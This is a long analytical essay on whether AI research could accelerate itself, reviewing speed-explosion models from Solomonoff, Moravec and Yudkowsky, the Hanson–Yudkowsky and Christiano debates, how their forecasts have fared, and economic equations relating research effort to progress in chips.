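David Chalmers gave the argument its usual name, the "speed explosion", in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which machines become more intelligent rather than faster. He argues that either could happen without the other, but that they work well together. If machines needed two subjective years to build successors twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and could repeat this indefinitely, then an infinite number of generations would fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. Chalmers adds that physics would stop this at some point, probably far above human ability.

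He credits the argument to two earlier writers. The first is the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, has two equations. The number of computer scientists, human and artificial, is c, with c = 1 at the moment when a dollar buys computing power x = 1. Money spent on AI at a rate R adds to the community:

dc/dt = Rx.

And the percentage growth of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community:

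d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where Solomonoff chooses A so that the cost of computing halves every four years while c stays at 1. Once artificial scientists match the human ones in number, the cost halves in two years instead. For any positive R, c becomes infinite after a finite time. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars, so that ten thousand such machines, roughly his estimate of the whole computer science community, would cost 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million a year from that point would bring on the infinity in about eleven years. Ten times that spending would shorten the wait to about four and a half years, and a tenth of it would stretch it to more than twenty.

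The loop in these equations works by increasing the number of researchers, not their speed. Chalmers says in a footnote that Solomonoff "also" discusses a "population explosion", but it is the only explosion that Solomonoff calculated. The mathematics would look much the same if c stood for the total thinking done per year, since doubling the number of scientists has the same effect in the equations as doubling their speed. But Yudkowsky prefers speed because discoveries have to come in order, and that reason would then count against Solomonoff's version, which assumes that more researchers can substitute for more time. Solomonoff partly saw this, and suggested in an afterthought that one machine with n times the capacity would produce much more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas better than separate scientists can.

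Chalmers's other source is a web essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager, *Staring Into the Singularity* (Chalmers calls it *Staring at the Singularity*). Yudkowsky (1996) announced it in *Sites*, a mailing-list message of 18 November, and said its purpose was to drive home how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be. The passage Chalmers quotes begins "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work". Two years after machines match people, their speed doubles. It doubles again after a year, then after six months, three months and six weeks. This is the later series with a two-year doubling time, and unlike Solomonoff's equations it is plainly about speed. According to Chalmers, the essay also predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating hardware trends. By 2010 it was labelled "obsolete", and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the method behind it.

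The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the calculation as differential equations some years before Yudkowsky did. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) lets W be the world's knowledge and assumes that each unit added to W multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor, so that V = exp(W). People working at a steady pace add to W at a steady rate, which gives ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work and add to W in proportion to their speed, V becomes infinite in finite time, as in the 26-month model.

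Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. Yudkowsky's model starts when machines think as fast as people, but Moravec's equation can start earlier. With an eighteen-month doubling time, if computers contribute 1% as much as people at the start, the curve reaches infinity after ten years. For most of that time it looks like ordinary Moore's law, so someone watching only the curve would get little early warning. If computers already contribute as much as people do, it reaches infinity after eighteen months.

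Moravec called his own starting point, V = exp(W), "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. The programmer Hal Finney, who had presented similar mathematics, objected that diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers would keep knowledge from growing in proportion to computing power. Hanson quoted Finney's message in *Re* (1999).

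### Faster, or infinitely fast

The conclusion of the numbered argument is that progress speeds up when the researchers do. This weak claim is easy to confuse with the strong claim that progress diverges within a few years, reaching infinity in the equations and the limits of physics in reality.

The strong claim depends on the exact form of the feedback. In the 26-month model, the rate at which speed grows, ds/dt, is proportional to s². One factor of s comes from Moore's law being a percentage increase, and the other from faster researchers getting through their subjective months sooner. If each eighteen subjective months of work added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, the first factor would disappear and ds/dt would be proportional to s alone. Speed would then grow exponentially, without becoming infinite at any date. The weak claim holds in both cases, since in the second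 one researchers of fixed speed would have made only linear gains.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact boundary between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't. If a quantity x grows at the rate x^p, it reaches infinity in finite time for any exponent p above 1, while p = 1 gives a plain exponential. He had been surprised to find that p = 2 was enough. Growth at the rate x(1 + log x) falls between these cases and gives an exponential of an exponential, which stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, x again reaches infinity in finite time.

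Whether p is exactly 1 or slightly more makes little practical difference. With p = 1.01, in Moravec's units, x becomes infinite at t = 100. By then even plain exponential growth would have multiplied x by more than 10⁴³, and any real process would have reached a physical limit long before, so what matters in practice is how quickly growth reaches that limit. CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, makes the complementary point that exponential growth need not be explosive, using the example of a savings account that earns 1% interest.

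Few people have believed that progress would actually become infinite. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and predicted only a growth factor of at least 100. Kurzweil, in a later discussion with Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, found it hard to justify any exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and notes that few people, if any, find the one involving infinite progress plausible. He compares models that contain infinities to theories of gravity, which also have infinities at certain points but remain useful everywhere else. The objection that nothing can become infinite therefore does not refute the weak claim.

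Yudkowsky concedes in the 2013 paper that we might not believe the 36-month estimate, or even that the real curve would look roughly like the calculated one before it met physical limits. He defends the qualitative prediction that research "ought to go substantially faster" once researchers can use their results to speed themselves up, with the old Moore's law as a floor far below the new one. The four numbered steps don't establish "substantially", since an extra 2% would satisfy them. In the same passage, he also suggests more boldly, as something one "might say", that any reasonable model of how hard chips are to build will produce faster-than-exponential growth once researchers run on them. This is close to the strong claim, and it depends on how quickly the work gets harder, which none of the premises specify.

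### Why Yudkowsky stopped relying on Moore's law

In 2008 Yudkowsky called Moore's law "a red herring" and said he used it only because it made a simple example. In 2013 he explained that at seventeen he used to ask what happens to the doubling time when computers do the research, but that he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would have quicker ways to improve itself than waiting for a factory.

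One option for an AI is to spread onto hardware that already exists. Yudkowsky compares investments by their rate of interest, and he would expect an AI to turn to a new generation of chips from a plant like Intel's only after its other options had run out, because the returns come so slowly. New plants had also done little to speed up single processors since 2004.

The other is better algorithms, from which he expected the largest gains. His example is computer chess. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor doing 2.4 billion. The newer program played far better with about a fifth of the computing speed, and Yudkowsky notes that chess enthusiasts put in a tiny fraction of the effort that Intel put into its chips. But chess is a narrow field with an exact measure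 of success, so it can't show that the algorithms behind general reasoning have as much room to improve.

He acknowledges that the first capable AI might already use a large share of the world's computing power and still think slowly, which would leave little spare hardware for it to spread onto. He replies that a program which needs that much hardware probably has poor algorithms, and so has more to gain from better ones, though he says he is unsure about this. He still expects very fast thinking to arrive at some stage, because processors already do simple steps one after another far faster than neurons can, and a program that needs fewer steps for each thought will think faster on the same chip.

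Much of the later debate has taken the same approach. For example, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought holds computing power fixed and asks whether AI systems that improve AI software could keep accelerating on existing chips.

The premises also apply fairly well to software, because until recently people wrote all of it, and they worked at one speed. An AI can start using a better program without waiting for a factory, so the continuous version of the calculation fits software better than the series does. But the eighteen-month figure doesn't apply, because it came from the history of chips. Working out a date for the software loop requires first measuring how fast people were improving AI programs and how much more work each further improvement took.

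## Hanson's case for trusting past trends, and the dispute over which past

By 2008, Hanson had estimated how much economic growth would next accelerate by looking at the few times it had sped up before and assuming the next speed-up would be similar. He did not measure how hard it is to improve a chip or a program. The world economy then took about fifteen years to double, and he expected that time to fall to between a week and a month. Like Yudkowsky, he expected an enormous speed-up, but he objected to how Yudkowsky argued for it.

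### Test near, apply far

Hanson gave his main objection in a short post called "Test Near, Apply Far", reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky. He wrote that new theories are "easy, way too easy" to invent, and that a theory about something remote can sound convincing simply because nobody can check it. His rule is to test a theory first on nearby cases, where people already know a lot. For example, someone who thinks they know how Einstein came by his insights should check whether their account also fits more ordinary insights, which are much easier to study.

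The rule matters more as an argument gets longer. If an argument has six steps, and each is 90% likely to be right given the ones before it, the chance that all six are right is about 53%.

Hanson also rejected Yudkowsky's division between deep causes and surface similarities. He argued that any way of thinking about a thing ignores some details, and that which details matter depends on the question. A hammer's colour and texture are superficial to a carpenter but not to someone choosing a decoration for a wall. For the arrival of machine intelligence, Hanson preferred the concepts of economists who study growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them out on real economies, while Yudkowsky had largely worked out his concepts for himself.

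Hanson then tried to test those concepts on history. Yudkowsky thought that the biggest accelerations come from changes to whatever is doing the improving. Evolution normally produces better animals without changing how evolution works, but the invention of sex changed the process itself. Hanson took this to imply that growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. But humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth by similar factors, although humans should have had by far the largest effect. Writing also couldn't plausibly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

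Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. He also thought population and output were poor measures of what he had in mind. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves than before. This point about measurement is reasonable, but it leaves him with little evidence. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to cause a speed-up if earlier changes had no visible connection with past speed-ups. Yudkowsky answered that he needed less evidence because he only used his theory to answer easy questions.

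This defence works for the weak claim about Moore's law. Anyone who has worked with engineers knows that they spend part of each project thinking, so the claim that faster thinking would save time has passed Hanson's test many times. A theory that explains the history of life and also predicts a takeover by one machine has not passed that test.

Hanson's rule protects people from bad theories, but it may also leave them unable to predict an unprecedented event. Yudkowsky asked how someone could have used the rule to foresee human intelligence, when nothing like it had existed before. Hanson conceded that an observer before humans might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

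### The growth modes

Hanson's own forecast began with curve fitting. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) assembled 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit the whole series well, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

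| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size of the largest) | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The last doubling time is shorter than the fifteen years economists observed because Hanson's equations treat industry as still taking over from the older economy. If the next era speeds up growth by one of the same three factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

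Ten years later, Hanson gave a version for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where growth speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250 and the economy then doubles every week to every month. (Dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so the range probably starts from the 6.3 years in the earlier paper.) If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. It has already doubled ten times in the industrial era, which suggests that the next jump is overdue. The brain era had sixteen doublings, and if the industrial era has as many, the jump will come around 2075.

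Hanson based the forecast on a causal argument as well as the pattern. He asked what could speed up the whole economy, and ruled out improvements to farming, energy or transport because each accounts for only a small share of it. Human labour has a much larger share, with about two-thirds of income in rich countries going directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would remove the shortage of labour. Factories could make these machines faster than parents can raise children, their cost would fall as computers got cheaper, and a larger economy would then spend more on improving computers. The argument doesn't require machines smarter than people. Like Yudkowsky, Hanson reasons from causes to the direction of change, and he reaches the same weak conclusion by another route.

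They disagree about whether one project could do all this by itself. Hanson's comparison was with Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. By 1968 his group had demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from earlier breakthroughs because information leaked more easily between competitors.

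Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people using them, so in Yudkowsky's terms very little of the improvement fed back into making further improvements. The case is good evidence about teams with better tools, but it leaves open what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

Hanson gave the growth pattern a quarter to a half chance of breaking, and added that a break would be "only one or two bits of surprise", about as surprising as a coin landing heads once, or twice in a row. But that leaves at least a half chance that the pattern roughly continues, which is a lot of confidence to base on so few jumps.

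### Other curves through the same data

The forecast also depends on the equations used to fit the data. In the same paper Hanson tried adding four exponentials together. This fitted almost as well as his preferred equations, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it put the next doubling time anywhere from about eighteen days to four years. His first announcement of the work, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had given a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote only that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days. Between these versions, Hanson changed the equations and some of the estimates for prehistory.

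In the preferred model, industry's contribution overtakes the older economy's in 2020, when the growth rate should be halfway between the rates of the two eras, or nearly 6% a year. The world economy actually grew by 3 to 4% a year in the decade before 2020, slower than when Hanson wrote. This casts doubt on the model's 6.3-year doubling time, but less on the larger forecast. If we start from a doubling time of twenty years instead and apply the same three factors, the next doubling time is four to seven weeks, which would still transform the world.

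A more basic problem is that history may not consist of separate eras. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution, but points out that continuous acceleration could explain this just as well as a new mode of growth. Continuous acceleration suggests a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity early in the twenty-first century. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for output reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%.

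A third reading gives most weight to recent data. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900, and someone who extrapolates only from that period will expect it to continue at about the same rate. It also describes an argument from ignorance, according to which even someone who trusts none of the detailed models should give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much over history. This argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish whether the probability should be 5% or 50%.

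People who agree to rely on economic history still have to choose which part of it to extend. Depending on their choice, they get a doubling time of weeks, a doubling time of decades, or a curve that goes to infinity.

### Who chooses the reference class

The choice becomes wider once people look beyond economics. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who applies the outside view to AI picks different past cases. Kurzweil uses Moore's law and predicts that the doublings will continue smoothly, while Hanson uses economic eras and predicts one sudden jump to a faster rate. Others group the whole idea with prophecies of a new world, which they say have a 0% success rate, and predict that nothing much will happen.

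These people can't all be right. The 0% figure in particular is less solid than it sounds, because it comes from counting prophecies. Farming and industry each brought about a new world, though few people prophesied either.

In reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one class of "singularities" has already assumed most of their conclusion. He gave the example of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. Someone could predict this from seeing other people die after drinking it, while someone who had never seen a poisoning could work out what the poison would do to the junctions between nerves and muscles. The first method requires the cases to be alike in the relevant way, and Yudkowsky thought that people use causal reasoning to decide whether they are, often without noticing.

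He gave a good example of the problem. If the next great innovation were a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy would then double in seven years. But the innovation could instead be an AI that rewrites its own code and thinks millions of times faster than people. It would be odd to predict a doubling time of one month in both cases. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, and that he did not claim growth would be the same whichever innovation came next. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that his figure is a kind of average over possible futures, and the question about AI research concerns only one of them. Someone who knows that the innovation is AI should adjust the average before using it.

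Yet causal models can be chosen as freely as reference classes. Yudkowsky admitted this in a post called "Underconstrained Abstractions". He wrote that the record of Moore's law fits the two stories about calendar time and thinking time, but also one in which investment grows exponentially while its returns diminish. He made the same complaint about a theory of economic growth in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. The number of possible combinations soon becomes so large that people can never explore them all. A good fit to growth data therefore supports only the claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, not the theory's account of where ideas come from.

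Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was concluding from this that his own abstractions were just as good. The question was fair because Yudkowsky was at least as free to choose his curves for the difficulty of improving a mind as the economists were to choose theirs. If both sides can choose their models freely, a good fit to the past is weak evidence for either model. Forecasts made in advance are a better test, and by 2021 people were asking Yudkowsky for some.

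### The debates of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano expected AI to have huge effects, and had argued that the world economy would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He based this partly on the history of technology. Computers, aeroplanes, trains and solar panels began as poor products and improved for years before they mattered much. Christiano thought AI would do the same, and that Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons.

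Yudkowsky said that one could just as easily point to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that the Wrights' machine also had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that by then aviation had become an industry. Even the atomic bomb, his most extreme case, took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for roughly a third of the world's spending on munitions. They agreed that their disagreement was about whether to compare AI with an innovation or an industry, so this was another dispute over the reference class.

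Yudkowsky kept treating the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a problem for Christiano's view. Christiano compared this success with the earlier trend. Go programs had improved steadily for decades, by around 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for a flaw in how DeepMind measured strength, Christiano first estimated that the successor was seven to nine years ahead of the trend, then settled on about ten.

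This is a bad miss for trend extrapolation. Christiano explained it by saying that very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put serious money into it, so there were easy gains left to make. That is a plausible causal explanation. He trusts trends in industries where many people are already spending heavily, because they will have found most of the easy gains. His position is more sensible than extending every trend, but it requires forecasters to judge how crowded a field is before deciding whether to trust its trend.

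Christiano's equally serious complaint was that if AlphaGo supported Yudkowsky's view, that view should also make other predictions that people could check before the end of the world, and he could not get Yudkowsky to give any. When Yudkowsky was asked what the graph of computer chess should look like, he sketched a few jumps and added that he had no strong opinion.

A few months later, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked a different kind of forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, had estimated when people could afford to train an AI able to transform the economy. She estimated the computing power required from "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, or all the computation in the evolution of brains. She gave most weight to estimates for training an artificial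 network about as large as a brain. She then extended trends in hardware, spending and algorithms to find when they would meet the requirement.

Yudkowsky objected that an AI would use computing power differently from a brain, so the amount a brain uses was no guide to when AI would arrive. He compared this to predicting AI's arrival by asking when computers will use a brain's 20 watts, which nobody does. In the comments, Carl Shulman, who had also taken part in the 2008 debate, defended forecasting from inputs. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, so he thought computing power should come first in any forecast. Vanessa Kosoy answered that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing better algorithms. She doubted that any reasonable amount of hardware would let the search methods of older game programs match AlphaGo.

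Christiano used chess to compare progress in hardware and software. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power that the winner used. With modern hardware, the same amount of computing power would have cost less than a thousandth as much. By that measure hardware mattered more, but software looks far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs gain so little from extra hardware. Someone choosing a trend to extend would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same two programs, depending on which year's standard they used.

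### How the forecasts have fared

The 2021 exchange included a dispute over the oldest forecast of this kind. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a machine needs 10 trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Yudkowsky counted this as a failed prediction of AI around 2010. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread it, and that Moravec meant something like "between 2010 and 2030", with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, looked at Moravec's book and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, so by 2038.

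The forecast, as Christiano reads it, looks much better in 2026 than it did in 2021, because AI systems now do a great deal of skilled intellectual work. Someone in 1988 who simply extrapolated hardware growth would have predicted the right few decades for this. The forecast was much less useful for predicting the year, and the robots with human-like dexterity that it predicted have not yet appeared.

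Cotra's central estimate in 2020 was around 2050, and two years later she revised it to about 2040. The change fits Yudkowsky's worry that a precise calculation can hide how much the answer depends on a few uncertain inputs. It also counts in favour of her method, because people could see which inputs had changed and correct them.

The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky contains several predictions from 2008 that we can now check. Hanson guessed that people would copy human brains into computers before anyone wrote an AI directly, and that this would take two to six decades. He accepted the opinion of most experienced AI researchers that success at writing one directly was many decades away. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, but AI built in other ways has advanced quickly. Both men discussed "hand-coded" AI as the main alternative to copying brains, and neither expected programs that learn most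 of their abilities from huge amounts of text.

Yudkowsky did better on whether AI would be general. He doubted that anyone could build a machine to do a job like biology research without its also being able to learn many other jobs, and today's leading systems are general. He did worse on the path that AI would take. He thought it unlikely, though possible, that programmers with only partial insight would use enormous amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and he wrote that this would count against him "to some degree" if it happened. Language models followed something close to that path for years. His prediction that such an AI would not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion is still being tested. Hanson has so far been right that no single project would get far ahead of all the others.

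The 2021 debate included a smaller test of the same disagreement. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had very few applications. He compared it to a self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations and is worth almost nothing. Christiano thought that AI already looked like an industry growing in an increasingly predictable way. Language models soon had an enormous market even though they still made plenty of mistakes, which fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's.

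Yudkowsky won his best-known formal forecast against Christiano, which was on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had also thought it more likely than not that AI would fail, so the result favours him by a factor of about two, which is about one bit of evidence. It also counts more against Christiano's guess about where a gold medal lay on the curve of AI progress than against his belief that progress follows such a curve.

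These results are too few and too mixed to show that one method is better. More recent forecasts have not been very stable. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such questions, expected dates for transformative AI moved much closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but in the second half of the year they moved back and ended up later than where they had started. The long-run economic record can't have changed that much in a few months, so forecasters must have been responding mainly to the latest models and to each other.

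Hanson's forecast has become less specific over time. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the next transition "sometime in the next few centuries". It would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. In the autumn of 2026, he was writing mainly about cultural drift in *Overcoming Bias*, the danger that societies keep changing their values without feedback on whether the changes help them survive. He warned that unless people find new ways to adapt, civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely". Such a collapse would also break his series of growth modes.

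## Does steady progress show a limit, or effort keeping pace with difficulty?

Hanson's forecast depends on growth speeding up suddenly, as it has a few times before. People who believe in a speed limit rely instead on the fact that chips have improved at almost the same pace for decades. An essay on the website Metastable about saturating the learning curve argues most bluntly that sixty years of steady progress can only mean the chip industry has been running at its maximum rate.

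Over those decades the industry grew enormously, companies rose and fell, and there were booms and recessions. If the pace of progress had depended on effort, it should have risen and fallen with it. The pace barely changed, so perhaps something else set it, just as a theatre's doors limit how fast a crowd can leave, however many people are pushing from behind. In that case, faster engineers would not speed up progress.

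The steady pace of Moore's law doesn't necessarily mean that progress was as fast as it could be. It may have been at its limit, or researchers may have put in more and more effort as the problems got harder. We can't tell which from the graph of Moore's law, because it shows only the rate of progress. To find out, we have to look at how much research went in.

### Computers that help design computers

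Russell, the commenter who pointed out that growing help from computers had not shortened the doubling time, made a more careful case for a limit. He inferred that each generation needs more machine intelligence than the last just to keep the doubling time constant, because engineers solve the easy problems first. He admitted that this was an explanation in hindsight. Still, if machine help has so far only kept the doubling time from growing, more of it might do no better.

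*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* (rwallace, 2010), an essay on the website LessWrong, turned the same observation into a general theory. Each generation of chips needs twice the computing power of the last to design in a given time, but also supplies twice as much, so the design time stays the same. The essay finds similar patterns in computer chess, where each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points, and in space travel, where each real advance took many times more energy and labour than the one before. On this view, computers have been improving themselves for decades, and the result is steady exponential growth instead of an explosion.

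Both arguments depend on computers supplying a large part of the research effort, which Yudkowsky doubted. He guessed that using ten-year-old computers would add about a month to each doubling for Intel's engineers, which implies that a hundredfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 5 or 6%. By the same estimate, doubling their computing power would speed them up by about 1%.

Jed, who had worked at Intel, told him in a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that this was wrong. Jed thought progress was close to proportional to computing power. A chip's speed depends on the slowest paths that signals take through it, and engineers find these paths by simulating the chip's physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel could go through a design cycle hundreds of times as fast. The cycles had actually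 stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, as Russell and rwallace would expect.

However, Jed was confident only about design. The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and much of the work to improve that process is physical experiments. He had never been a process designer, so he conservatively assumed that better computers would make no difference there. This is a big exception, since Moore's law is about the number of transistors.

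Yudkowsky told Jed he hadn't known that chip makers depended so heavily on simulations. He asked whether the doubling of transistors should now slow down, since single processors had stopped getting faster. If single-processor speed had set the rate of progress, transistor counts should have fallen behind the trend after 2004, but they didn't. And if engineers could instead spread their simulations over many processors, Intel could have got ahead of the trend by buying more of them. Jed answered that software for many processors is hard to write and few people can write it. He may have been right, but it would be odd if this difficulty had eased at just the rate needed to keep Moore's law going. It seems more likely that computing power was one input among several.

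Tim Tyler, who also thought that Moore's law already involves feedback, had a different objection. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, only Intel loses access to new computers. But people elsewhere also use Intel's chips to write the software tools that Intel uses and to design the other parts of its computers. If everyone had to go back to old machines, Intel would probably lose more than a month per doubling. So computers probably contributed more than Yudkowsky guessed, though nobody in the discussion could say how much.

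### Kurzweil's answers

Kurzweil had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky when they first met in 2001. Yudkowsky had asked why Kurzweil's chart stayed on the old trend long after the point where machines were projected to overtake the human brain.

According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's law going by making the necessary technology possible. In the same conversation, Kurzweil suggested that difficulty might rise in step with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky took him to be treating Moore's law as the basic fact and assuming that superintelligence would somehow have to adjust to it. Yudkowsky adds that it would be unfair to hold Kurzweil to an improvised reply, and that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.

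Yudkowsky responded, "But why should that be true?" He accepts that the difficulty may rise sharply at some point, but thinks AIs doing research would probably have made large gains by then. He finds it unreasonable to expect chips to become much harder to build "coincidentally exactly as AIs started doing research".

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that difficulty and intelligence just happen to match. But two quantities can also keep matching because people adjust one to the other. In a footnote, Yudkowsky himself raises the possibility that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep chips on the expected trend, while the underlying difficulty rose irregularly. In the comments on his 2008 post, he gives a possible motive. If customers value each doubling about equally, Intel would spend just enough to deliver a certain percentage improvement.

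If this is right, Moore's law is smooth because of managers' decisions, and the irregularities would show up in their budgets. Yudkowsky thought the idea was testable, because someone at Intel must have made those decisions, but he didn't see how to test it with easily available data.

The same idea could explain the trend in Kurzweil's chart. Companies with AI researchers might run just enough of them to stay on the old trend and save the rest of the money. That would be a choice rather than a speed limit, and a competitor or a government could choose to go faster.

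### An equation for research

Economists who study growth have a standard equation for the relation between effort and difficulty. Write A for the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and R for the research effort that people put in each year. The growth rate of A is then

(1/A) dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this equation for the economy as a whole, with the number of researchers as R.

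The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the work gets harder. If β is zero, each doubling of A takes the same amount of research, which is what Yudkowsky assumed when he calculated that chips would reach infinite speed in 36 months. If β is positive, each doubling takes more research than the one before.

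Suppose now that progress is steady, so that A grows at a constant rate g_A. The right-hand side of the equation then has to stay constant too, although A^(−β) keeps shrinking as A rises. This can happen only if R^λ grows fast enough to make up for it. If effort grows at the rate g_R, the condition is

λ × g_R = β × g_A, or g_A = (λ/β) × g_R.

The fraction λ/β is the returns ratio, r, which is how many times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When effort grows by a steady percentage, cumulative effort grows by the same percentage, so we can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this method for AI. The method works when both rates are constant, which economists call a balanced growth path.

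If effort grows at a steady rate, progress settles into a steady exponential for any positive λ and β. If A grows faster than r × g_R, difficulty rises faster than the added effort can offset, and growth slows down. If A grows more slowly than that, the added effort more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up.

The equation has no maximum rate. If research effort started to grow twice as fast, progress would eventually settle at twice its old rate. An industry with no maximum rate would produce the same straight line on a chart, so steady progress doesn't prove that a maximum exists.

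The equation also explains why booms and recessions hardly show. Suppose λ is 1 and a recession cuts research by a tenth for one year. The industry then makes nine-tenths of its usual progress that year and ends up about five weeks behind schedule, which is much too small a delay to see on a chart that covers sixty years.

### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares progress with research effort in various industries, products and firms. Moore's law is one of its main examples. They found that the usual doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

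We can use this to estimate r for chips. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort. If we take the period as 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21 or 22 times at the usual pace of once every two years, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. The growth rates give the same answer. With continuous compounding, density grew about 35% a year (equivalent to 41% compounded yearly) and effort grew just under 7% a year, a ratio of about 5.

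Each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, and these increases compound. Assuming the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the latest doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two if the industry had kept its research staff at its early-1970s size.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as one did in 1970, so it is not surprising if it also takes 25 times as many researchers. (The published figure is 18 times, but a 25-fold rise in effort over 25 doublings of density would still give an r of about 5.4.) Each researcher now achieves over a million times more than in 1970 if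 progress is measured in transistors, but far less if it is measured in doublings.

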